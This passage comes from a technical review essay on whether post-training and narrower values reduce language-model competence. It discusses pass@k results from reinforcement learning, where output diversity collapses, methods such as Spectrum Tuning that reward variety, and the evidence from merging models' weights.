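Huang and colleagues also applied SafeChain to a reasoning model called LIMO32B. Its GPQA score fell from 49.49 to 41.41, but its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the training didn't make the model safer, adopting the intended value can't explain its loss of ability.

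Safety training is a poor test of whether narrower values make models less capable, because it need not narrow a model's political or moral views. People who disagree about immigration or taxes can agree that a model should refuse to help someone build a bomb.

These results don't rule out some harm from narrower values. A model can lose points for several reasons at once, and most of the tests cover mathematics, programming, reading or factual knowledge, where political and moral values matter little. A model with narrower values might do just as well on these tests but get worse at questions such as how immigration affects support for welfare spending, where people with different values may look for different evidence.

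### An experiment that varies only the values

A direct test would train the single-value copy and the plural copy of a model on the same number of preferences about the same questions, with raters who share their values for the first and raters who don't for the second. The two sets of preferences would have to match in answer length and in the strength of the model's existing preferences, since Kim, Lian and colleagues' results suggest that these can change the loss by several points. To separate the effect of different values from the effect of inconsistent labels, the researchers would also need a third copy, trained with labels reversed at random often enough to match the disagreement in the mixed group.

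A search found no such experiment. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that few papers try to train a model to match the range of human values at all, which may be part of the reason. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes close in design because it varies who provides the feedback. But it also varies the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method, and its argument is about how well models reflect different people, not whether they solve more problems.

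Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines, from one model's pretraining text and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total amount the same. After post-training, this model averaged 48% on the seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on the unfiltered text. Removing a large body of opinion therefore made little difference to the scores. This is only a partial comparison, because the filter removed most of a subject, with all the opinions on it, rather than one side of a disagreement about values.

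## Does post-training narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

Most tests of the alignment tax score a single answer to each question, so they can miss a narrowing in the range of approaches a model tries. In Slocum and colleagues' geometry example, a model that always tries classical construction will fail no matter how many attempts it gets, whereas the base model would probably have tried coordinates eventually and solved the problem. To detect this loss, researchers have to let each model try the same problem many times.

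### Scoring many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's score on a test is its average success rate over all the problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.3. Post-training raises that probability to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other.

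| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Narrowing can raise or lower competence, depending on how many attempts count. The tuned model is better for someone who takes the first answer. The base model's higher score over ten attempts helps only someone who can check the answers and recognise a correct one.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

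1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 3 answers out of 10 are correct, there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Putting p = 0.3 straight into the first formula would give 0.51, and that shortcut is too low on average.

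### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which involves no human preferences. A program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training, with up to 1,024 attempts at each question.

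The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

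With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programming tests, where a guess is very unlikely to pass, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

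They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model with each of six algorithms and tested the results on new questions from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 went from 69.1% to between 67.0% and 69.7%, rising slightly for three of the six algorithms. On MATH-500, which is easier, it rose slightly for all six. These figures don't fit the paper's broader statement that base models consistently outperform trained ones when k is large.

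The loss became clearer with longer training using one of the algorithms, GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

| Training steps | Pass@1 on new problems | Pass@256 on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 more points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. Pass@1 on the training problems climbed from 26.1% to 42.5% over those 300 steps, so the model was mostly improving on questions it had already practised. Stopping after step 150 would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

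### Can reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems.

However, whether a solution "already exists" in a model depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, random text would contain a correct proof. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, it has arguably only made an existing solution more likely, but anyone using the model would call that a new ability.

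*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns from the attempts that earn a reward, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful reasoning to reinforce. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to struggle at the edge of what a model can do. The paper argues that a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, can overcome this. To test whether the range of solvable problems has really expanded, it checks whether the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

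Some evidence suggests that post-training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports research in which reinforcement learning found solution paths that the base model lacked entirely, given enough training time and new kinds of reasoning task. The survey also reports the opposite finding, that trained models often fail on new problems because their attempts have become too similar, and lose the ability to solve some problems they once could. Yue and colleagues' programming results contain a small exception to their conclusion. In one batch of problems, the trained model solved 20 and the original 23, but one of the 20 was a problem the original had never solved.

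Training time alone can't explain the disagreement, since longer training reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiment. But they reused the same 2,000 mathematics problems throughout, and a model trained on unfamiliar tasks may have more to learn. Their runs were also short and their models small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that narrowing can happen than that it must.

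Post-training can widen the range of problems a model solves when the new solutions come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learnt to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Its new abilities came from a single teacher, so a model doesn't need varied viewpoints in its training to solve a wider range of problems.

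### Where the variety goes

A drop in pass@k shows that a model has lost solutions, but not which part of its training removed them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) investigated this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

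Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

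Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and it lost most of its diversity at that stage. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think, then trained on answers from a wider set of sources, and typically recovered about 40% of what Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the composition of the data matters as well as the training method, though Instruct also had an extra round of fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. DPO then removed most of the diversity Instruct had recovered, and both lines finished with about a third of the original diversity.

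Much of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of correct answers separately on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the overall drop remained when they looked only at correct answers. The share remaining was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

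Even a large loss of diversity didn't necessarily reduce the number of problems a model could solve. On GSM8K, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, even though Think's 16 answers differed little in meaning. The HumanEval results hint at a reduction. Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% versus 81.2%) but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% versus 98.2%).

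A third line of models, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity but answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Taking a vote among 16 answers improved accuracy much more for the more varied models than for Think, but the base model's majority answer was still less accurate than Think's first answer.

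### Forks in the road

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation of how data narrows a model. They point to "forks in the road", places in a worked solution where several next steps look equally reasonable and the text doesn't explain why the author chose one. A model that imitates many such solutions learns to commit to a path without learning how to choose among the options.

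They tested this with puzzles made of simple sums. Each puzzle defined variables in terms of one another and asked for the value of one of them. Two chains of sums led from the starting variable, but only one reached the target. Some models trained on solutions that worked forwards from the start, so they had to choose a chain at the first step. Others trained on solutions to the same kind of puzzle that worked backwards from the target, which required no choice. The backward models soon solved nearly every puzzle, however many attempts they were allowed. The forward models kept improving on the first attempt, but their success rate over many attempts rose and then fell. By the end of training, they were as confident when they chose the wrong chain as when they chose the right one. Adding a short explanation of each choice to the forward solutions prevented the decline in success over many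 attempts.

A second experiment used GSM8K problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. In one version of the data, each problem had only one type of solution, while in the other, each problem appeared with both. Success over many attempts fell sharply with the first version and only slightly with the second, even though both had the same overall mixture. Models trained on one type of solution per problem became increasingly likely to use a single type for each new problem, apparently based on irrelevant features of the wording.

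Collecting data from many kinds of people may not preserve diversity if only one person answers each question. A model might learn which viewpoint usually goes with which question and express only that one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test viewpoints, but their result suggests that several answers to the same question would preserve more variety than the same number of answers, each to a different question.

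After post-training, a model can sometimes still reach solutions that it almost never produces. Nguyen and colleagues made trained models begin their answers with different words, chosen from the eight that each model was most likely to start with. This recovered much of the lost success over many attempts, and for moderate numbers of attempts it worked better than making the model's choice of words more random. Changing the format of the answers doesn't always help, though. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell and diversity didn't return.

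### What pass@k misses

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on how often a model is right. If two models each solve a problem 30% of the time, they have the same pass@k, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses five. Researchers still often treat a high pass@k as a sign that training has preserved a model's variety.

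Rath and colleagues trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic in two ways. One method was GRPO, and the other trained the model to imitate the shortest of its own correct answers to each problem. They ran each method with three random seeds, then tested the trained models on 100 new problems.

| | GRPO | Imitating its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
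| Variety of wording in correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Each problem has only one right answer, so the extra answers were wrong, and Rath and colleagues found that most of the gap came from GRPO making fewer mistakes. The difference in wording among correct solutions is better evidence, and it remained when they cut all the solutions to the same length. But the greater variety brought no detectable benefit. The more varied model was less accurate on the first attempt, and the two models' accuracy was indistinguishable after 32 attempts.

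On the hardest problems from MATH-500, neither kind of training significantly improved on the starting model. With up to four attempts per problem, the copy trained to imitate its own answers scored about 3 points lower than the starting model. Researchers need to measure diversity and coverage separately, because a model can become more varied in one setting while solving fewer problems in another. The experiment involved one small model, so the result may not generalise.

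### Tasks with many good answers

Researchers had already measured the loss of variety on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, showed that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found highly uniform answers across a wide range of model families and sizes. The effect can extend to users. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas less distinct from one another.

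The loss is easy to miss because post-trained models don't necessarily repeat their words. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for stories, Think scored much higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). An AI judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader who wanted one story would probably have been happier with Think.

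Variety counts as competence when a task calls for many different answers and a program can check them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used 22 such tasks, asked each model for 100 answers and counted how many were both valid and different. Without examples, three post-trained models gave an average of 12. Their base models gave 6, because most of their answers were invalid. With three examples and a description of the task, the base models gave 44 and the post-trained models 21. Post-training had helped the models understand what was wanted, but it had made them worse at finding different ways to provide it.

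### Rewarding different answers

If narrowing reduces competence, training that prevents it should raise scores. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tried such training in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They first showed that as a model settled on fixed answers to the problems it could solve, it also tried fewer different answers on the ones it couldn't, even though it got no reward on those.

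Their simplest remedy reduces the reward for an answer that repeats others in the same batch. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and an answer matches three of the others, its reward falls by an amount proportional to 3/8. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests at the end of training, with pass@1 first in each pair and pass@32 second.

| Model and training problems | Ordinary training | With the penalty for repetition |
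|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, easier problems | 21.5% / 39.5% | 23.8% / 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder problems | 19.6% / 36.2% | 22.7% / 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, easier problems | 38.1% / 59.3% | 38.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harder problems | 39.9% / 58.0% | 41.2% / 59.4% |

Both scores rose in all four cases, which is the best evidence here that preserving variety can make a model more competent. The first-attempt improvement is especially interesting because more variety could easily have made the model less reliable.

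But part of the gain came from avoiding the damage of training for too long, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right time would have gained less from encouraging variety. On the harder problems, Llama's pass@32 peaked at 47.4% during ordinary training, then fell to 36.2%. When Song and colleagues compared the runs at their best points instead of at the end, the penalty raised pass@1 by about 0.5 to 1.1 points and changed pass@32 by half a point or less in either direction.

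Song and colleagues also tried a bonus for rare answers, proportional to 1/√N for an answer the model had already given N times. This helped the models solve more of the training problems, but Qwen's final pass@1 on the tests was slightly lower than with ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the bonus kept sending the model back to answers already marked wrong. Subtracting a constant, so that the bonus became a penalty once the model had given an answer often enough, raised pass@1 in all four cases, by up to 4.6 points. Pass@32 rose in three cases and fell from 59.3% to 57.8% in the fourth.

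### Training on the full range of answers

Song and colleagues' method encourages a model to search more widely for one right answer. Spectrum Tuning is also meant to preserve the variety of human opinion. Its lead author, Taylor Sorensen, also led the work that defined the three kinds of pluralism.

The method uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, poems of a given type and draws from a shuffled deck of cards. Each training example has a task description followed by many possible answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. For the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that might follow. As more answers appear, it can adjust its predictions, for example by inferring a person's views when all the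 answers come from that person.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the results with the original base models and the developers' post-trained versions. On the 22 tasks with many valid answers, the tuned models gave an average of 37 different valid answers when given no examples, compared with 12 for the developers' versions. They also matched the spread of human opinion better. On a set of international survey questions, the distance between Gemma 3's answers and the public's was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the developer's version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Across all 21 comparisons of this kind, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10, about as well in 10 and worse in one.

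The gains did not extend to questions with a single correct answer, where the tuned models did about as well as their base models and generally worse than the ordinary post-trained versions. Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes the method as improving both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. That is true relative to a base model, which often fails to produce a valid answer. But a developer who chose the tuned model over an ordinary post-trained one would give up some accuracy and some reliability in following instructions to get more variety.

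The ordinary versions had far more training in answering questions, so this doesn't show that pluralism lowers ability. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the two aims might be compatible in one model, but they also consider that the aims may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each. The comparison with the base models is the most relevant to the claim that preserving diverse values improves competence, and it showed roughly no change.

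### Do varied solutions mean varied values?

Most of the evidence about narrowing concerns a model's methods and answers, not its values. Training with a program that checks arithmetic can narrow a model's solutions, even though the program's rewards don't depend on political views. Song and colleagues rewarded different final answers to problems with only one correct answer, so most of the variety they rewarded consisted of mistakes on the way to a solution.

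The two kinds of narrowing could still be connected. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on all of them. In the Think line, questions about contested values had one of the largest losses, 78% of their diversity. If narrowing can spread from solved mathematics problems to unsolved ones, perhaps training a model towards one political outlook could also make its mathematics less varied. But the same pattern would appear if a common cause, such as imitating two teacher models, narrowed both without either affecting the other. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing how many mathematics problems the single-value and plural copies of a model each solve in 256 attempts, but none of these experiments made that comparison.

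Varied text also doesn't always mean varied opinion. On the questions about contested values, Think's answers had become much more similar in overall meaning but still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several positions or just being inconsistent. They warn that a model could also lose whole viewpoints while its answers stay varied, for instance by arguing for the same immigration policy in a dozen ways.

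Varied values are most directly linked to competence on tasks about people's values. Sorensen and colleagues gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and asked them to predict the person's other answers. The ordinary post-trained models were right 39% to 41% of the time, and the models with Spectrum Tuning 42% to 44%. The predictions can be checked against the person's actual answers, so the improvement is a small but real gain in competence. A model that has kept track of how people differ is better at predicting what a particular person thinks about immigration, but Sorensen and colleagues didn't test whether it is also better at predicting how immigration will affect welfare spending.

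## What do merged models show?

A developer who has post-trained a model usually still has the earlier version, with the weights that the training changed. Model merging combines the two versions into one model. In the simplest case, each weight of the merged model lies somewhere between its old value and its new one:

θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

Merging averages the weights of an earlier and a later version of a model, and α is the later version's share of the average. Setting α to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the later one. If post-training raised a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, α = 0.25 puts it at 0.3. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original. Some merged models score higher than both originals. Keeping more of the earlier model's variety could explain this, but averaging weights can also restore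 skills lost in post-training or cancel out accidents of training, and neither effect depends on values.

### Why averaging weights can work

A network multiplies weights together from layer to layer, so the average of two good networks can be useless. For example, suppose a toy network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies its input by w₁w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. Real networks can fail in the same way. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment with pairs of image classifiers trained from scratch on the same data in different orders. Averaging a pair's weights gave a classifier no better than guessing.

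Merging works much better when both models start from the same pretrained one. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and the resulting models often lie in a single region of low loss, so the points between them have low loss too. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) adopt the working hypothesis that, on any reward, a merged model scores at least the weighted average of its parents' scores. They checked it by experiment and proved it only for simplified cases. Even if the hypothesis holds, a merged model can score lower than the better parent.

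### When a merged model behaves like an ensemble

A first-order expansion shows when averaging weights comes to the same thing as averaging outputs. Let θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ be the merged weights and f(x, θ) a model's output for input x. Expanding each parent's output around the merged model gives

f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ∇f·(θ₁ − θ₂)

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ)∇f·(θ₁ − θ₂),

where ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Multiply the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, leaving

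(1 − λ)f(x, θ₁) + λf(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ).

The left side is the ensemble's output and the right side is the merged model's. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the parents. In the toy network, the weights (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) both multiply the input by 1.2, and their average multiplies it by 1.21. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are much further apart, and the error is as large as the output.

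Parent models that are close together therefore give a merged model most of an ensemble's benefit, but they also tend to make similar predictions, which leaves little error for an ensemble to remove. Wortsman and colleagues found that pairs of image classifiers gained more from merging when fine-tuning had moved them in more different directions from their common starting point. They could produce such differences by changing the learning rate, the random seed or the way they altered the training images. When the learning rate was too high, however, some models were separated by a region of high error, and averaging them produced a worse model.

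They also derived an approximation for the difference in loss:

merged model's loss − ensemble's loss ≈ [α(1 − α)/2] × (V − C).

C measures how sharply the merged model's loss curves upwards along the line between the parents. V measures how much the parents' outputs differ across the answers to which the merged model gives high probability, after an adjustment to its confidence. A dip in loss between the parents therefore favours merging, while disagreement on questions where the merged model has low confidence favours the ensemble. Different perspectives could be most useful on those questions, so merging is least reliable as a substitute for an ensemble in the cases that matter most to the claim.

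### Going part of the way back

The best-known test of merging as a remedy for the alignment tax comes from Lin and colleagues, who tracked OpenLLaMA-3B's loss of translation and reading skills during RLHF. They compared merging the models from before and after RLHF with six other remedies:

- stopping training early
- two kinds of penalty on changes to the weights
- restricting training to a small set of added weights
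- penalising changes in the model's outputs
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

Every method gave up some reward to preserve skills. Merging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others at almost every setting.

They also tried replaying pretraining text during RLHF, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. Replay beat merging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was little more than 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the original collection, so it may have included too few examples of some skills. Merging uses the earlier weights, which encode what the model learnt from the whole collection.

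To explain the result, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its coat. If two models share n_o of their features and perform the same task, their accuracies are

one model: F((1 − p)√n)

merged model: F(√2(1 − p)n/√(n + n_o)),

where F is an increasing function. If the models use the same features, then n_o = n and merging gains nothing. If they share none, the merged model is as accurate as a single model with twice as many features. When the tasks have nothing in common, merging doesn't help either of them. In this theory, the gain comes from different perspectives on a shared task, and the models' values play no part.

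Lin and colleagues expected merging to help most in a language model's early layers, because these represent basic features, such as the meanings of words, that most tasks need. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and merged one block at a time. Merging only the first block improved both the reward and the language skills, while merging the other blocks produced different trade-offs. They then gave each block its own merging ratio, choosing the ratios that best preserved high-reward answers while keeping the average ratio fixed. This worked better than using a single ratio for the whole model. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the ratios began to overfit the reward.

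They also applied the three-ratio method to two 7-billion-parameter models already aligned with DPO. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Merged with its earlier version | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
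| Merged with its earlier version | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose after merging, though some by very little. The comparison leaves out the models' earlier versions, so it doesn't establish that the merged models beat both parents. Recovering skills that alignment training had damaged would be enough to explain the improvement, because the earlier weights still held those skills.

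### Newer and larger models

Merging a model with an earlier version of itself has since become a standard baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, for example, compares its own method with merging on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran the broadest recent replication, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They merged base models with their developers' post-trained versions, so the merges partly reversed all of the post-training, not just RLHF. They tested Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of their merges followed an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line merges gave similar results.

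The table shows their results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge and science, MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions. On ToxiGen, a higher score means less toxic text.

| Weight on the post-trained model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
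| 0.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 33.1 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained model) | 39.8 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a weight of 0.4, the merged model beat both parents on MMLU-Pro and, by less than a point, on GPQA. Hu and colleagues report MMLU-Pro gains of more than 4 points over the post-trained parent for the larger Gemma models, but the 0.4 merge gained only 1.9 points over the better parent, the base model. It also scored 17 points lower than the post-trained model on MATH and 36 points lower on IFEval, and its safety score was no better than the base model's. Even a merge with 90% of its weight on the post-trained model lost about two-thirds of the safety improvement from post-training.

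Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On GPQA, post-training raised the Gemma models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90% with no comparable rise in accuracy. Merging restored much of the calibration, but the base model was still better calibrated than either merge reported. So Hu and colleagues' claim that some merges improve on their parents without a trade-off holds only against the post-trained parent, and only for accuracy and calibration on particular tests. Merging also made answers to open-ended prompts more varied. SimBench tests how well models predict groups' responses to moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. The best merge scored 20.4 on it, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one.

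The merged model gave more varied answers, predicted people better and scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, as we would expect if preserving diverse values improves competence. But merging partly reversed every change that post-training had made, so reversing any of those changes could explain the higher MMLU-Pro score. Greater variety can't raise that score by itself, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model ranks first. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model into a narrow, overconfident region and that merging moves it to a broader one, but they have no formal theory of why merged models outperform both parent models.

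Neither they nor Lin and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. That training may move the weights further from their starting point, which would make the approximation behind merging less accurate. When Hu and colleagues moved further beyond the post-trained model by raising its weight from 1.1 to 2, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and the MATH score from 55.1% to 0.6%.

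### Merging models trained for different goals

Merging a model with its earlier version is mainly a way to undo forgetting. Developers can also merge models trained to satisfy different preferences. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes the alignment tax, which is a loss of pretrained skills, from conflicts among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which can occur even if a model forgets nothing.

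Merging can produce a compromise in such conflicts. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, w. One group's reward is 1 − w², which is highest at w = 0, and another's is 1 − (w − 1)², which is highest at w = 1. A model trained for either group gets 1 from that group and 0 from the other. Merging the two models gives w = 0.5, which gets 0.75 from both groups, though each group would still prefer its own model. Whether the merged model is also more competent depends on which weight scores highest on a separate test of ability. If it is 0.5, the merged model beats both originals, but if it is 0, the first group's model does best.

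Rame and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on different rewards and then averaged their weights in varying proportions. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other faithfulness to the article. Given a story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the completeness model mentioned the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy. The faithfulness model wrote only that "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death". As the faithfulness model's share of the average increased, the summaries generally became shorter and vaguer.

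The merged models performed about as well as models trained from the start on a weighted sum of the rewards. Merging saves much of the training, because a user can choose a different compromise by changing one number. But merged models that did better on one preference did worse on the other. When Rame and colleagues measured the summaries with general-purpose quality scores, the merged models scored between their parent models.

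The researchers also tested models on finding the object in a picture that a phrase describes, a skill that a program can check. They trained one model for small objects, another for medium objects and a third for large ones. Training for small objects worsened performance on large ones. An equal merge of all three did about as well across the sizes as the original model, so merging repaired the damage from specialising but added no skill.

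The clearest cases in which merging models with different goals produced more than a compromise come from image generation and image captioning. Rame and colleagues trained two image generators, each using a different model of aesthetic taste as its reward. One taste model was based on ratings of photographs and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. A merge with 10% or 20% of its weight on the second generator beat the first generator on the first's own reward. An equal merge of five captioning models, each trained on a different measure of caption quality, improved on the starting model on four of the five measures. However, the rewards were similar to one another, and they measured taste or overlap with human-written captions, not the ability to solve problems.

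### When the goals conflict

Rame and colleagues compared merging models trained on separate rewards with training a single model on the combined reward, and found that merging's relative advantage grew as the rewards became more alike. In captioning, merging did worse when one of the two rewards was METEOR, because optimising for it lowered scores on the other measures. In image generation, merging did worse when they added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images. This reward conflicted with image quality because the detector for unsafe images flagged low-quality images less often.

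They also derived a limit on the harm in a simplified case, where each reward falls away from its peak like a parabola. If two rewards matter equally and each model loses the same amount, Δ, when scored on the other's reward, the best merge falls short of the best possible compromise by at most

[(M − 1)/(2(M + 1))]² × Δ.

Here M is the largest ratio, in any direction, between the two rewards' curvatures. If the rewards have the same shape, M is 1 and merging loses nothing. At M = 2 the shortfall is at most about 3% of Δ, and at M = 10 it can reach 17%. Conflicting rewards may also drive the parents so far apart that a path of good models no longer connects them.

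Safety and helpfulness can conflict. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), safety training raised a Llama 3 model's rate of harmless answers from 47% to 90% but lowered its win rate for helpfulness from 50% to 36%. Helpfulness training raised the win rate to 68% and lowered the rate of harmless answers to 30%. The paper argues that merging such models can only gain some of one quality by losing some of the other. Its remedy is to rewrite the training questions so that a good answer has to be both safe and helpful.

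### Different values or different random seeds?

If plural values make merged models more competent, merging models with different values should improve ability more than merging models that differ only in other ways. This comparison is needed because a merged model can outperform its best parent even when the parents don't differ in values. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of an image classifier for the same task, with different training settings. The best copy classified 80.38% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, but adding copies to the average one at a time, and keeping only those that didn't lower accuracy on separate data, gave 81.03%. The same method raised a much larger classifier's accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and improved the language model T5 by 0.1 to 1.4 points on four text classification tasks.

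The parent models can differ even less than that. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) merged snapshots from a single training run, all trained on the same preferences. The best merge scored 0.99% higher than the final snapshot on an average of ToxiGen and TruthfulQA.

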